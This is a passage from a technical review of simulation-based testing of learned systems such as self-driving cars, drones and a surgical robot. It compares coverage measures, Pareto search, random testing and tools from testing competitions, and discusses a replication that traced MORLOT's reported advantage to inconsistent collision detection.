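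The number of valid failures is a better measure, but its results are less consistent. For TCP, a network that also uses the planned route, two of the three simulator pairs found clearly more valid failures than the single-simulator searches. For the network DAVE-2, the best single-simulator search found about as many as the best pair, so MultiSim's main benefit was that the tester had fewer false failures to sort out afterwards. Checking more than 6,000 failures took only a little over 25 hours, compared with about 1,395 hours for the searches, but it would take longer in a simulator with long runs.

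The share of failures that were valid also depended on the choice of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures for DAVE-2 were valid, but only about 26% of those for TCP were. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. A tester with a new system would not know in advance which pair to use.

The researchers trained a classifier to predict which tests the simulators would disagree about, so that the search could save time by skipping them. This raised the average number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but hardly changed it for the other two networks. The training data came from ten earlier searches, five of which the researchers ran specifically to find disagreements.

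Skipping disagreements can also discard real failures. Most of the roads the classifier skipped fell between clear passes and clear failures. On such roads, a slight difference in physics can change the result, and the real car might fail. In Udacity, for example, the simulated car could not steer as sharply as in the other two simulators. If the production car has the same limitation, the engineer needs to see failures that occur only in Udacity.

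Requiring agreement is even riskier when one simulator is much simpler than the other. In the SimFusion experiments, most disagreements were failures that the simple simulator missed. Simulators may also agree on a failure that isn't real because they share a fault. Donkey and Udacity, for example, both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. It is safer to use agreement to decide which failures to examine first, while keeping the rest.

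### Replaying failures on real machines

Running the test on the physical system is the most direct check, but it is slow and sometimes dangerous. Practitioners consider the gap between simulation and reality a serious problem. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners at a car maker rated 12 open questions about testing. The question about this gap scored 4.2 out of 5, just behind the top two, which each scored 4.4.

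In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers used a real self-driving car on a track to repeat two tests that had failed in simulation. The car behaved unsafely in five of the eight runs and hit the pedestrian in one of them. Among the runs of tests that had been safe or only just safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The simulation therefore helped predict whether the car would be safe, but its distances could be far off. In one test, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

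*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a similar share for drones. The search tool SaFUZZ found seven types of failure in simulation, only one of which the developers had noticed in 18 months of simulations and real flights. The researchers tried six of the seven on physical drones, and four recurred. The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The geofence worked in the field, so the fault was probably in its simulated version. With only six failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share that recurs is about 22% to 96%.

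Evidence from industrial robots is more favourable, but it is based on engineers' opinions. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), eight engineers tried a search tool called Surrealist, and participants said its simulated failures matched those they had seen on real robots. One would still repeat the tests on a real robot.

A simulator can also get the frequency of a failure wrong. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016), a robot that hands objects to people failed to register their grip in 20% of simulated tests but only 3% of physical ones. Other failures occurred in the physical tests but not in the simulation. The researchers adjusted the simulated pulling force by trial and error until the simulated failure rate roughly matched the physical one. This made the simulator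 more accurate for a failure they already knew about, but gave little evidence about failures nobody had yet seen.

Some real failures never appear in simulation. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone bug that affected about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never occurred in the simulator. A tester would need 20 real take-offs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A simulated failure that does not recur in one or two flights may therefore still be real, unless the tester can explain why the simulation and the flights differed, as with the geofence.

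## Coverage of the failing region

Even when every reported failure is real, all of them may come from one small part of the failing region. Testers use coverage figures to judge how much they have missed, but "coverage" has at least five meanings.

| What the tester covers | What full coverage supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of parameter values | Every combination of any *t* listed values has run at least once | Failures that need more than *t* values together, or a value not on the list |
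| Neuron activations | The tests have activated every neuron, or every part of its range | Whether the network's outputs were right |
| Cells of a feature map | Some test has each combination of features, such as many turns and sharp turns | Other tests with the same features |
| The input space | Every possible input lies close to one that has run | Failing regions that fit between the tests |
| The failing region | Every known failure lies close to one that the search found | Failures that nobody knows about |

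Only the last kind compares the failures found with the failures that exist. It is also the hardest to measure, so it matters how well the others can substitute for it.

### Counting activated neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a threshold in at least one test. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as a replacement for code coverage. Ten random inputs executed all of the code in the study's networks but activated less than 34% of their neurons, which left room for further tests to increase neuron coverage.

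Later measures are finer. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond the range seen in training. Surprise coverage compares a test's whole pattern of activations with the patterns from the training data.

A test set can reach complete neuron coverage and still be too small for most engineers to consider it thorough. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 handwritten digits, with small adjustments, were enough for complete coverage.

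Most of the evidence also suggests that these measures are poor guides to fault finding. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested whether coverage correlates with the share of adversarial images in a test set, which are images altered slightly to make the network fail. Five measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation. A sixth, checked on 200 test sets of 1,000 images, had a correlation of −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator.

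*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the opposite, a significant positive correlation between coverage and failure rate in every model tested. It counts only the pathways through a network that its method identifies as critical, so the result is evidence for a targeted measure, not for counting all neurons.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that a coverage measure is badly designed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test set of only edge cases can find many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour. But a tester can't use a coverage score to work out how many failures remain.

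Kim and colleagues mainly criticize Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure that uses no thresholds. It measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. They show that adding a test can lower the NLC score, which violates a basic property of coverage. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

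NLC's designers deal with this by updating the score only when the update would raise it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the two with outputs of 10 and −10 run first, and 62.5 if the other two do. Kim and colleagues found that shuffling a set of test images lowered the score by up to 10.42%, and that the network's last layer contributed over 89% of the total.

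They recommend judging coverage measures by real faults made by developers or by faults inserted on purpose. In a small trial, they created 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The standard test images exposed 44 of them. Images with adversarial noise too weak to change the original network's answers exposed 46, although NLC's designers had assumed that such a set was weaker. A difference of two is too small to show that the noisy images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption.

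Comparisons of this kind have been slow to set up because researchers released each measure as a separate prototype, and some released no code at all. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these measures in one tool. It computes neuron coverage and its variants, surprise measures, coverage of learned features and of decision boundaries, and the share of deliberately altered networks that a test set distinguishes from the original. ADEPT makes a fair comparison easier to run, but it adds no new measure and reports no results on fault finding, so it does not change the evidence against neuron coverage. It also works on stored datasets, so it assesses tests of a network in isolation rather than tests of a car in traffic.

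### Visiting every cell of the input space

A more direct approach is to divide the input space into cells and run one test in each. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed opening. Each test input consists of two angles and a depth. The paper divides the positions the robot can reach into 5,075 cells and sorts the failures into seven patterns by the path of the needle's tip up to the first violation. In one pattern, the tip leaves the eye safely and then touches forbidden tissue from the outside.

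| Method | Runs | Cells visited | Failures | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Random testing | 4 × 4,603 | 52% per search | 624 | 6 |
| Genetic search | 4 × 4,603 | 12% per search | 16,477 | 7 |

Tests that covered every cell missed four of the seven patterns, because two inputs in the same cell can fail in different ways, or one can fail while the other passes. The genetic search found all seven while visiting 12% of the cells.

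The genetic search had an advantage in this comparison because it had over three times as many runs as the cell-by-cell test and started with information from earlier exploration. Random testing, with as many runs as the genetic search, found six patterns, and the seventh appeared only once among the genetic search's 16,477 failures. At the rates seen in random testing, 5,075 random runs would find between three and four patterns on average. Visiting every cell therefore had no clear advantage over drawing the same number of tests at random. Jiang and colleagues do not describe any part of the robot's software as learned, but this problem is not specific to conventional controllers.

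### Measuring distance to known failures

Sorokin and colleagues, in their study of valet parking, measured coverage of the failing region itself. They first ran a grid of tests over the whole search space and kept the ones that failed as a reference set. The measure, which they call Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), is the average distance from each reference point to the nearest failure that the search found:

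CID = (1/|Z|) Σ min ‖z − x‖

Here Z is the reference set, the sum runs over every z in Z, and the minimum is over every failure x that the search found. A lower value is better, and zero means the search found every reference point exactly.

Suppose there is one input variable, and the reference failures lie at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One search finds three failures close together, at 0.5, 0.51 and 0.52. Another finds only two, at 0.1 and 0.9.

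| Distance from reference point | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest of 0.5, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| To the nearest of 0.1, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The search with fewer failures scores better because its failures are spread out. Unlike NLC, this measure can't get worse when a tester adds a failure, and the order of the tests doesn't affect it.

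The measure's weakness is its reference set. A failing region that falls between the grid points doesn't count, and a small region with few grid points barely affects the average, even if its failures have a separate cause. The result also depends on how the inputs are scaled. A start time that ranges over 5 seconds counts for more than a walking speed that ranges over 1.5 m/s, unless the tester rescales them.

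The grid also takes a long time to run. With 25 values for each of the three parking variables, it took 15,625 runs, or about 87 hours at 20 seconds each. With six variables, it would take about 155 years. Sorokin and colleagues therefore intend CID for comparing search methods on small problems, not for everyday testing.

### The argument against Pareto search

They developed the measure to test a claim about methods such as NSGA-II, which is that a Pareto search is unsuited to covering the failing region. The argument has five steps:

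1. The search optimises several scores at once and prefers tests that no other test dominates.
2. The oracle marks out a failing region with as many dimensions as there are scores. With distance and speed as the scores, "closer than 0.7 m and faster than 1 m/s" describes an area.
3. A Pareto front has at least one dimension fewer. With two scores, it is at most a curve.
4. The front can therefore cross the failing area only along a thin line, however long the search runs.
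5. The same is true of the test inputs. If no variable or score is redundant, the failing inputs fill a volume in a three-dimensional search space, while the Pareto-optimal ones form a surface at most.

In the earlier five-test example, test C fails under this rule, but test B dominates it, so NSGA-II drops C before B when the population is full. An engineer may still need C, because its failure could have a different cause.

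The premise about the failing region holds for most driving tests, where the oracle sets a threshold for each score, but it requires at least as many input variables as scores. With three variables and five scores, the set of possible results has at most three dimensions, so the failing region can't have five and the argument doesn't apply.

Sorokin and colleagues state the step from scores back to test inputs without proof, and it can fail when the scores are constant over a region of inputs. For example, if the fitness function gives every collision a distance of zero and treats all speeds above 2 m/s as equally bad, every collision above 2 m/s ties for the best possible score. The inputs that produce these collisions are then all Pareto-optimal, and they can fill a whole volume of the input space.

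A real test set also differs from a complete front because it is finite, and a finite set of tests has dimension zero whether a search or a random number generator produced it. As more tests are added, random tests gradually fill the failing region, while tests on the front only fill the front more densely. The argument can be used to predict where a Pareto search will end up, but experiments are needed to show how much this matters after a few thousand runs.

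### Random testing covered more

Sorokin and colleagues compared random testing with three Pareto searches:

- ordinary NSGA-II
- a diversified NSGA-II, which also rewards distance from earlier tests and replaces the worst tests in each generation with random ones
- OMOPSO, a particle swarm, in which each candidate moves through the search space, drawn towards good positions that it and others have found

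Each method ran ten times on the parking system, with 2,000 simulations per search. The researchers repeated the analysis with three definitions of failure, from loose to strict. The stricter ones require the car to be closer to the pedestrian and moving faster. The table gives the average CID, where lower is better.

| Definition of failure | Share of the grid that fails | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | Particle swarm | Random testing |
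|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | **0.073** |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | **0.171** |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | **0.272** |

Random testing had the best average in every row. Its lead over NSGA-II was statistically significant for the loose and medium definitions, over the diversified version only for the loose one, and over the swarm for all three, though narrowly for the strict one. With only ten searches per method, the differences that weren't significant may still be real.

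The second system was a network that recognises handwritten digits. The searches bent the strokes of a 5 until the network confidently chose another digit. Each search used 1,000 images, and there were 20 starting images. Random testing covered the failures significantly better than all three Pareto searches, under every definition. This result is weaker evidence about real faults, because bending a 5 far enough turns it into something else. The researchers limited the size of each change to make this less likely.

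Diversifying NSGA-II did help. On average, it closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing, but it never moved ahead.

### How far the result reaches

For every method, the researchers kept all the failures the search came across, as a tester might, not just those on the final front. In one parking search, NSGA-II found 429 failures under the loose definition and random testing found 89. Extra failures can only improve the CID, so NSGA-II had an advantage, but it still did worse because its failures lay close together. The experiment included failures outside the front, so it doesn't strictly test the argument about dimensions, which concerns the front alone. It does show that NSGA-II concentrates too many of its runs in too few places.

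Rare failures are a more serious limit. NSGA-II scores 3.2 times as high as random testing under the loose definition of failure, but this ratio falls to 2.0 and then 1.6 as failures become rarer. Even under the strict definition, 0.4% of the grid fails, so 2,000 random runs would find about eight failures. If only 0.01% failed, 82% of random searches of that length would find nothing, and any method that found a single failure would cover more than those searches. For digits, between 18% and 27% of the grid failed, so random testing can find failures easily.

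The parking system also had only three input variables. With 89 random points in a cube with sides of length 1, a typical location is about 0.14 from the nearest point. With the same number of points in ten dimensions, the distance is more than 0.5. Random testing can't cover a large space with a few thousand runs either, and the experiments don't show which method would degrade faster as variables are added.

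Earlier studies disagree on whether search gives more variety than random testing. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Humeniuk and colleagues found that random testing produced more varied tests than NSGA-II for a lane-keeping system. Ebadi and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm's failures were further apart on average than those from random testing. Neither study measured coverage of the failing region, and a high average distance doesn't guarantee it, because half of the failures could lie at one end of the region and half at the other, with none in between.

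Guided search can still outperform random testing. On the same parking system, Sorokin and Kerscher's search with a support vector machine found over three times as many distinct failures as random testing. They compared failures by their scores rather than by the distances between test inputs, so the result isn't directly comparable with the CID. Still, their method draws new tests from the whole predicted failing region, not just from around the best tests, which is consistent with the argument against Pareto search.

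The criticism applies only when the aim is to cover the failing region. NSGA-II reached its first parking failure sooner than random testing did. A tester who wants to know how small a change to an image can cause a given amount of damage can read this from the Pareto front.

### Novelty search and the edge of the failing region

Pure novelty search rewards a test only for being unlike earlier ones, whether or not it is closer to a failure. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presented DeepJanus, which combines novelty search with NSGA-II to trace the boundary between passing and failing. The diversified NSGA-II in the parking study borrowed DeepJanus's reward for distance and its replacement of weak tests.

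Each candidate in DeepJanus is a pair of similar test inputs, and the aim is for one to pass and the other to fail. In the parking example, the car might stop in time when the pedestrian sets off after 3.4 seconds but not when the same pedestrian sets off after 3.5. The search has two objectives:

- Maximise the pair's distance from the nearest pair in the archive, minus a constant times the distance between its own two members.
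- Minimise the product of the two members' safety margins, where a margin is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. Any pair whose product is zero or negative gets the best score, −1.

The product is 3 whether both members pass with margins of 2 and 1.5 or both fail by those amounts, so the search moves back towards the boundary from either side. When one member passes and the other fails, the pair is eligible for the archive. The search adds it if it is far enough from every archived pair. Otherwise, the search compares it with its nearest neighbour in the archive and keeps the pair whose members are closer together.

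Riccio and Tonella tested a good and a poor version of each of two systems, a digit classifier and a network that steers a car along a lane. They then checked whether the failing input in each pair was a fair test. A digit was fair if a person recognised it as the original digit, and a road was fair if its sharpest bend met the US guideline for the car's speed.

| System | Version | Failing tests that were valid |
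|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Good (99.1% accurate) | 69 of 90 |
| Digit classifier | Poor (84.3% accurate) | 82 of 90 |
| Lane keeping | Good (trained on varied roads) | 1 of 142 |
| Lane keeping | Poor (trained on one winding road) | 56 of 229 |

The lane-keeping results are more useful to an engineer. The good version left its lane almost only on roads with bends sharper than the guideline allows, while the poor version failed on dozens of acceptable roads. A raw count of failures would not have shown this difference. People who compared failing inputs from the two versions usually judged the poor version's inputs easier to read or drive.

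A boundary helps testers judge how far inputs can change before a system fails, but it gives little information about the interior of the failing region, where the worst crashes may be. It is also thin, like a Pareto front, so DeepJanus would need many pairs to outline a region in a large search space. In the study, DeepJanus's digits were further from a standard printed digit than DLFuzz's were, but DLFuzz doesn't try to spread out its tests, and the study didn't compare DeepJanus with random testing.

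### Feature maps

A feature map sorts tests by properties that people can understand and keeps the most dangerous test of each kind. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea, known as illumination search, to learned systems. The invented map below sorts tests of the parking system by two features. Each cell shows the closest distance in the worst test so far, and a distance below 0.7 m counts as a failure.

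| Pedestrian | Sets off early | Sets off midway | Sets off late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.1 m | 0.9 m | **0.4 m** |
| Medium | 1.4 m | 0.8 m | empty |
| Fast | **0.5 m** | 1.6 m | 2.2 m |

The program picks a filled cell at random, changes its test slightly, runs the new test and finds the cell it belongs to. It puts the new test in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a safer test. Suppose the program picks the middle cell and delays the pedestrian a little, and the new test falls into the empty cell. The program keeps this test even if the car stops 2 m away. NSGA-II would probably have discarded such a safe test, but here further changes to it can lead to a failure involving a medium-speed pedestrian who sets off late.

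To choose features for digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues labelled 630 images by hand and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with the boldness ratings at 0.67. They left out smoothness, on which people often disagreed, because no formula matched its ratings. For driving, they used properties of the road, such as the number of turns, and of the drive, such as how much the steering varied.

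For every pair of features, DeepHyperion filled more cells than DeepJanus and found failures in more cells. On digits, it also did better than DLFuzz. The largest gap was on a digit map of slant against boldness, where DeepHyperion found failures in over 250 more cells than the next-best tool. The largest gap in driving was on a map of the car's average distance from the lane centre against the variation in its steering. In ten hours, DeepHyperion filled about 112 cells of that map on average and found failures in 53 of them, while DeepJanus found failures in about 5.

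Part of this lead comes from the tools' different aims. DeepJanus returns only boundary pairs that differ enough from one another, so it necessarily returns fewer tests, and neither competitor tries to fill a map. The results are from 2021, and the comparison did not include random testing. Sorokin and colleagues left DeepHyperion out of their study because it isn't a Pareto method, so their experiments don't show how it would compare with the methods they tested.

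The finished driving maps had up to 25 × 25 cells. An empty cell may represent a combination that can't occur, such as a road with no turns and a sharp bend, or one that the search never reached. A cell without a failure shows only that the tests tried there passed. Two roads with the same number of turns and the same sharpest bend can still differ in the order of their turns, and the map keeps only one of them.

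The program also reports the share of tests in each cell that failed, and treats a cell as dangerous if the share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. This can help an engineer look for a cause. The interval assumes that the tests are independent, but many are slight variations on one another. The share also doesn't estimate how often the car would fail on such roads, because the search kept returning to the most dangerous examples it had found.

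## Search compared with random testing

In the parking study, random testing covered the failing region better than NSGA-II did. Many testers want only to find as many failures as possible in a limited number of runs. Guided search often does better at this, but its advantage depends heavily on how often the system fails.

### How much room guidance has

If a share *p* of the search space fails, random testing needs 1/*p* runs on average to find its first failure and finds about *pN* failures in *N* runs. No method can find more than one failure per run, so guided search can find at most 1/*p* times as many failures as random testing.

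| Share that fails | Average runs to first failure | Failures in 1,000 random runs | Largest possible gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3 | 340 | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 times |

The first row matches the collision rate of Tuncali and colleagues' covering array in the pedestrian scenario. At that rate, if NSGA-II started with 100 random tests, about 34 would fail before the algorithm had guided the search at all. At a failure rate of 0.01%, all 100 would almost certainly pass, so the fitness function has to guide the search from passing tests to failing ones.

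A guided search can do this only if the score improves as the tests get closer to a failure. If the score is flat around the failing region, as with the requirement about third gear, a small change to a passing test is no more likely to lead to a failure than a new random test. If the score gets worse closer to the failures, a guided search can do worse than random testing because it moves away from them.

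A tester who doesn't know *p* can begin with 100 random tests. If several fail, random testing may be enough. If none fail, *p* is probably below 3%, and the 100 results can serve as the starting population for a guided search.

### What a fair comparison needs

How soon a search finds its first failure depends heavily on luck. When *p* is 1%, random testing takes 100 runs on average, but about one search in ten succeeds within 10 runs, and one in twenty needs more than 300. A single search per method is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

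Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) were more careful than most in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. They compared EVITA, their search for dangerous interactions between several self-driving cars, with an earlier tool called DoppelTest. Both tools had the same time limit, and each ran in its own simulation environment and in the other's. They repeated every experiment ten times and chose an effect size as well as a significance test, because with enough repetitions almost any difference, however trivial, becomes statistically significant. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen search by one method beats a randomly chosen search by the other, so 0.5 means no difference. They count 0.714 or more as large.

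They also count distinct collisions separately from the total. Two collisions are distinct if they differ in the part of the car that was hit, the range of impact speeds or the range of impact angles, which gives 968 possible types. The comparison did not include random testing, so it doesn't show whether either tool is better than no guidance.

Comparing methods on the same search space is difficult because researchers build their tools for different simulators and describe scenarios in different ways. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of two tools that depend on LGSVL, a simulator that is no longer supported. Drivora brings five testing methods and 12 driving systems together in CARLA, with one format for scenarios. Its designers have so far published demonstrations but no comparison of the methods.

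They also found that the number of scenarios Drivora can run per hour grows almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulators. Random testing can use all the simulators at once, while a single annealing search can use only one. On a large cluster, random testing may therefore do better in the same number of hours, even when annealing does better in the same number of runs.

The budget also has to include the runs a method uses for training and tuning. Finally, every method needs the same oracle. One of the field's best-known results came from a difference in how two methods detected collisions.

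### MORLOT and its replication

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* introduced MORLOT, which tests a driving system by changing its surroundings while it drives. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. At each step, MORLOT picks one of 17 small changes, such as steering the vehicle in front, moving a pedestrian or thickening the fog.

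MORLOT tries to violate six requirements, including staying in lane and not hitting the vehicle in front. For each requirement, it keeps a table that estimates how much reward each change will earn in each situation. It follows the table for whichever remaining requirement is closest to a violation. The study reported that MORLOT detected significantly more violations than random search and two many-objective searches, MOSA and FITEST.

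Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with random search on the same three routes. They ran each method for 20 four-hour searches per route, twice as many as in the original study. They found an undocumented setting in the original code that changed how the program detected collisions. For MORLOT, the program counted a collision whenever the simulator's sensors registered one. For random search, the default setting ignored the sensors and counted a collision only if the calculated distance between the two objects reached zero. In most collisions this distance stayed slightly above zero, so the program did not count them for random search.

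The table shows the average number of violations per search.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distance only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Giamattei and colleagues reproduced the original result with the default setting. With the sensors on for both methods, MORLOT and random search did not differ significantly in how many requirements they violated or how quickly they did so, which showed that MORLOT's apparent advantage came from how the methods were measured.

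MORLOT learned little because its tables described each situation by 19 numbers at full precision. The same situation almost never occurred twice, so MORLOT could rarely reuse what it had learned. After violating the easier requirements, it spent much of its remaining time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic lights. Getting close to these objects earned high rewards, but none of the searches produced such a collision.

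In a second experiment, they replaced the tables with a neural network called DQN, which can treat similar situations alike, and gave it the single objective of making the car hit the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route.

DQN did poorly on the left turn because of its reward. It received a large bonus for a collision, but also a small reward at every step, which grew as the two vehicles got closer. It learned to keep the front vehicle close to the tested car without crashing. Under random changes, the front vehicle usually drove straight on at the start of the bend and hit an obstacle. This left it partly in the tested car's lane, where TransFuser ran into it.

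The collisions on the other routes had much the same cause, a stationary vehicle blocking part of the lane. DQN's higher counts therefore show that it repeated this failure more often, but not that it found more kinds of failure.

### Competitions for drones and self-driving cars

Competitions avoid some of these problems by giving every tool the same tasks, simulator and number of simulations. In the drone competition, tools place box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 m area to try to make a drone running the PX4-Avoidance software fly within 1.5 m of an obstacle.

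The tool that won both 2025 contests drew its tests at random, but from a narrow range that experts had chosen. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the tool, which is based on the observation that two obstacles can force the drone into an S-shaped path. The tool always places one obstacle across the route, with a third of it on one side and two thirds on the other. It places another close by, at a right angle, so that the drone can't swing wide after passing the first. The size, angle and position vary at random within set limits. A simplified simulator, about ten times as fast as the full one, then filters out tests in which the drone keeps a safe distance from the obstacles.

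This method uses experts' knowledge of how the drone plans its path, which sets it apart from plain random testing. That knowledge replaces much of the search, and no fitness function guides the choice of the next test.

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. They trained it on a flight along one straight line, then rotated and shifted the obstacles of other missions to match that line. With the network as a filter, 42% of the simulations brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle, compared with about 10% for the random generator that produced the training data.

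The network's advantage over random testing nearly disappears when the budget includes training. Training the network took 2,716 simulations, and running the tests it selected took another 900, which produced 375 failures. The random generator would have found about 353 failures in the same 3,616 simulations at its usual rate of about 10%. The network's advantage grows with each further mission because it needs no retraining. However, the random generator's 10% and the network's 42% come from different missions, and nobody measured the random generator's rate on the three missions used to test the network.

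Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the competition rankings with their new tool included. They already knew the missions and scoring rules, which gave them an advantage. For 2026, their tool came second to Intelligent-UAV-Gen. The order depends on how much variety counts towards the score. Another entrant, TLQD, had the most varied flight paths on all three missions, but only 21 of its 60 evaluated tests were failures. Shrinah and colleagues' tool had 58 failures out of 60, but some of the least varied flight paths. None of the rankings include plain random testing.

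In early editions of the self-driving-car competition, tools designed roads on which a car would leave its lane. In the 2026 edition, they instead ordered existing tests to reveal failures early. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports a single entry, ITEP4SDC. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for a random order, on a scale where an order that puts the failures first scores close to 1.

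That average covers only the 5,941 test suites that ITEP4SDC sorted. The tool failed on another 35,659. If a tester used a random order whenever it failed, the overall average would be about 0.54.

### The falsification competition

The ARCH competition includes random testing on every requirement, so it allows a more direct comparison. The results below are for inputs in a fixed format, such as a throttle that can jump only every five seconds. The ForeSee results discussed earlier under tree search came from a version in which tools could choose the shape of the input.

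The tool ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate model to earlier scores and uses it to pick the next test. Another tool, GLLMPro, prompts GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, to generate new tests from the requirement, the scores so far and a description of the inputs. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

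| Requirement | Random testing | CRLFal | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (1) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (14) | 10 (1) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (37) | 10 (161) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds at low rpm | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 9 (317) |
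| Fuel mix recovers after a throttle jump | 0 | – | 10 (2.5) | 10 (102) | 10 (1.3) |
| Magnet settles, 3% tolerance | 10 (277) | – | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | 10 (158) |
| Magnet settles, 4% tolerance | 4 (358) | – | 5 (809) | 0 | 10 (170) |

Random testing succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of the 29 requirements and in none on eight. On those 15, guided search could reduce the number of simulations but not improve the success rate. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others and not every team ran every benchmark.

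The fuel requirement illustrates the benefit of guidance. ConBO-LS samples 100 tests before it starts optimising, and it typically found a violation on the next run. Random testing found none in ten trials of 1,500 runs each, which suggests that less than 0.02% of the search space fails. On the engine and fourth-gear requirements, ConBO-LS usually found a violation within those first 100 tests, so those results provide almost no evidence about its guidance.

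The input format can matter as much as the method. On the 4% magnet requirement, ForeSee led by nine successes to none with the freer format, but only by five to four when the input had to consist of exactly three constant segments.

Part-X, one of the participating methods, estimates the share of inputs that fail, which would help testers decide whether they need guided search. But for one gear requirement, its 95% confidence limits were both zero, even though it had found a violation in all ten trials. Testers should check such estimates against a batch of random tests.

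### Why the results conflict

The failure rate explains much of the disagreement, but a rare failure is not always hard to find. In the fixed format, a 20-second drive has four throttle values and four brake values. Suppose the car exceeds 120 only if all eight are in the most favourable 30% of their ranges. The share of tests that fail would then be 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000, which would fit random testing's lack of success. Yet the inputs that cause such a failure are easy to guess, and FalStar tried full throttle with no brake early on. GLLMPro's first test violated the requirement in every trial, probably because it made a similar guess, though GPT-5 may also have seen this public benchmark during training.

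The number of variables therefore matters mainly when many of them have to take particular values together. A guided search can then improve them one at a time, while random testing has to get them all right in the same run. Variables that have no effect on the outcome can slow down a guided search, because it spends some of its changes on them, but they don't slow down random testing, because they don't change the share of tests that fail. Only four of MORLOT's 17 possible changes affected the speed or steering of the vehicle in front.

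The quality of the fitness function is harder to judge in advance. ATheNA, another ARCH entrant, used an extra fitness function for each requirement, written by hand after a study of the benchmark model. For the speed limit, ATheNA's simulated annealing found no violation in ten trials, even though this function rewarded a high throttle and a low brake, which seems right. On the engine requirement, it needed 83 simulations on average, compared with 19 for random testing. The approach helped on a requirement about second gear, where it needed 31 simulations and random testing needed 74.

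These simulation counts leave out the time people spend tuning the tools, including the time ATheNA's engineers spent studying the models. Another team chose two of its tool's main settings by trial and error, aiming for the smallest values that still led to a violation. Khandait and colleagues warn that tuning a tool for each experiment can take a lot of time. Random testing has no such settings, but someone still has to choose the input ranges. The drone competition shows how much that choice can achieve.

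### Predicting which tests will fail

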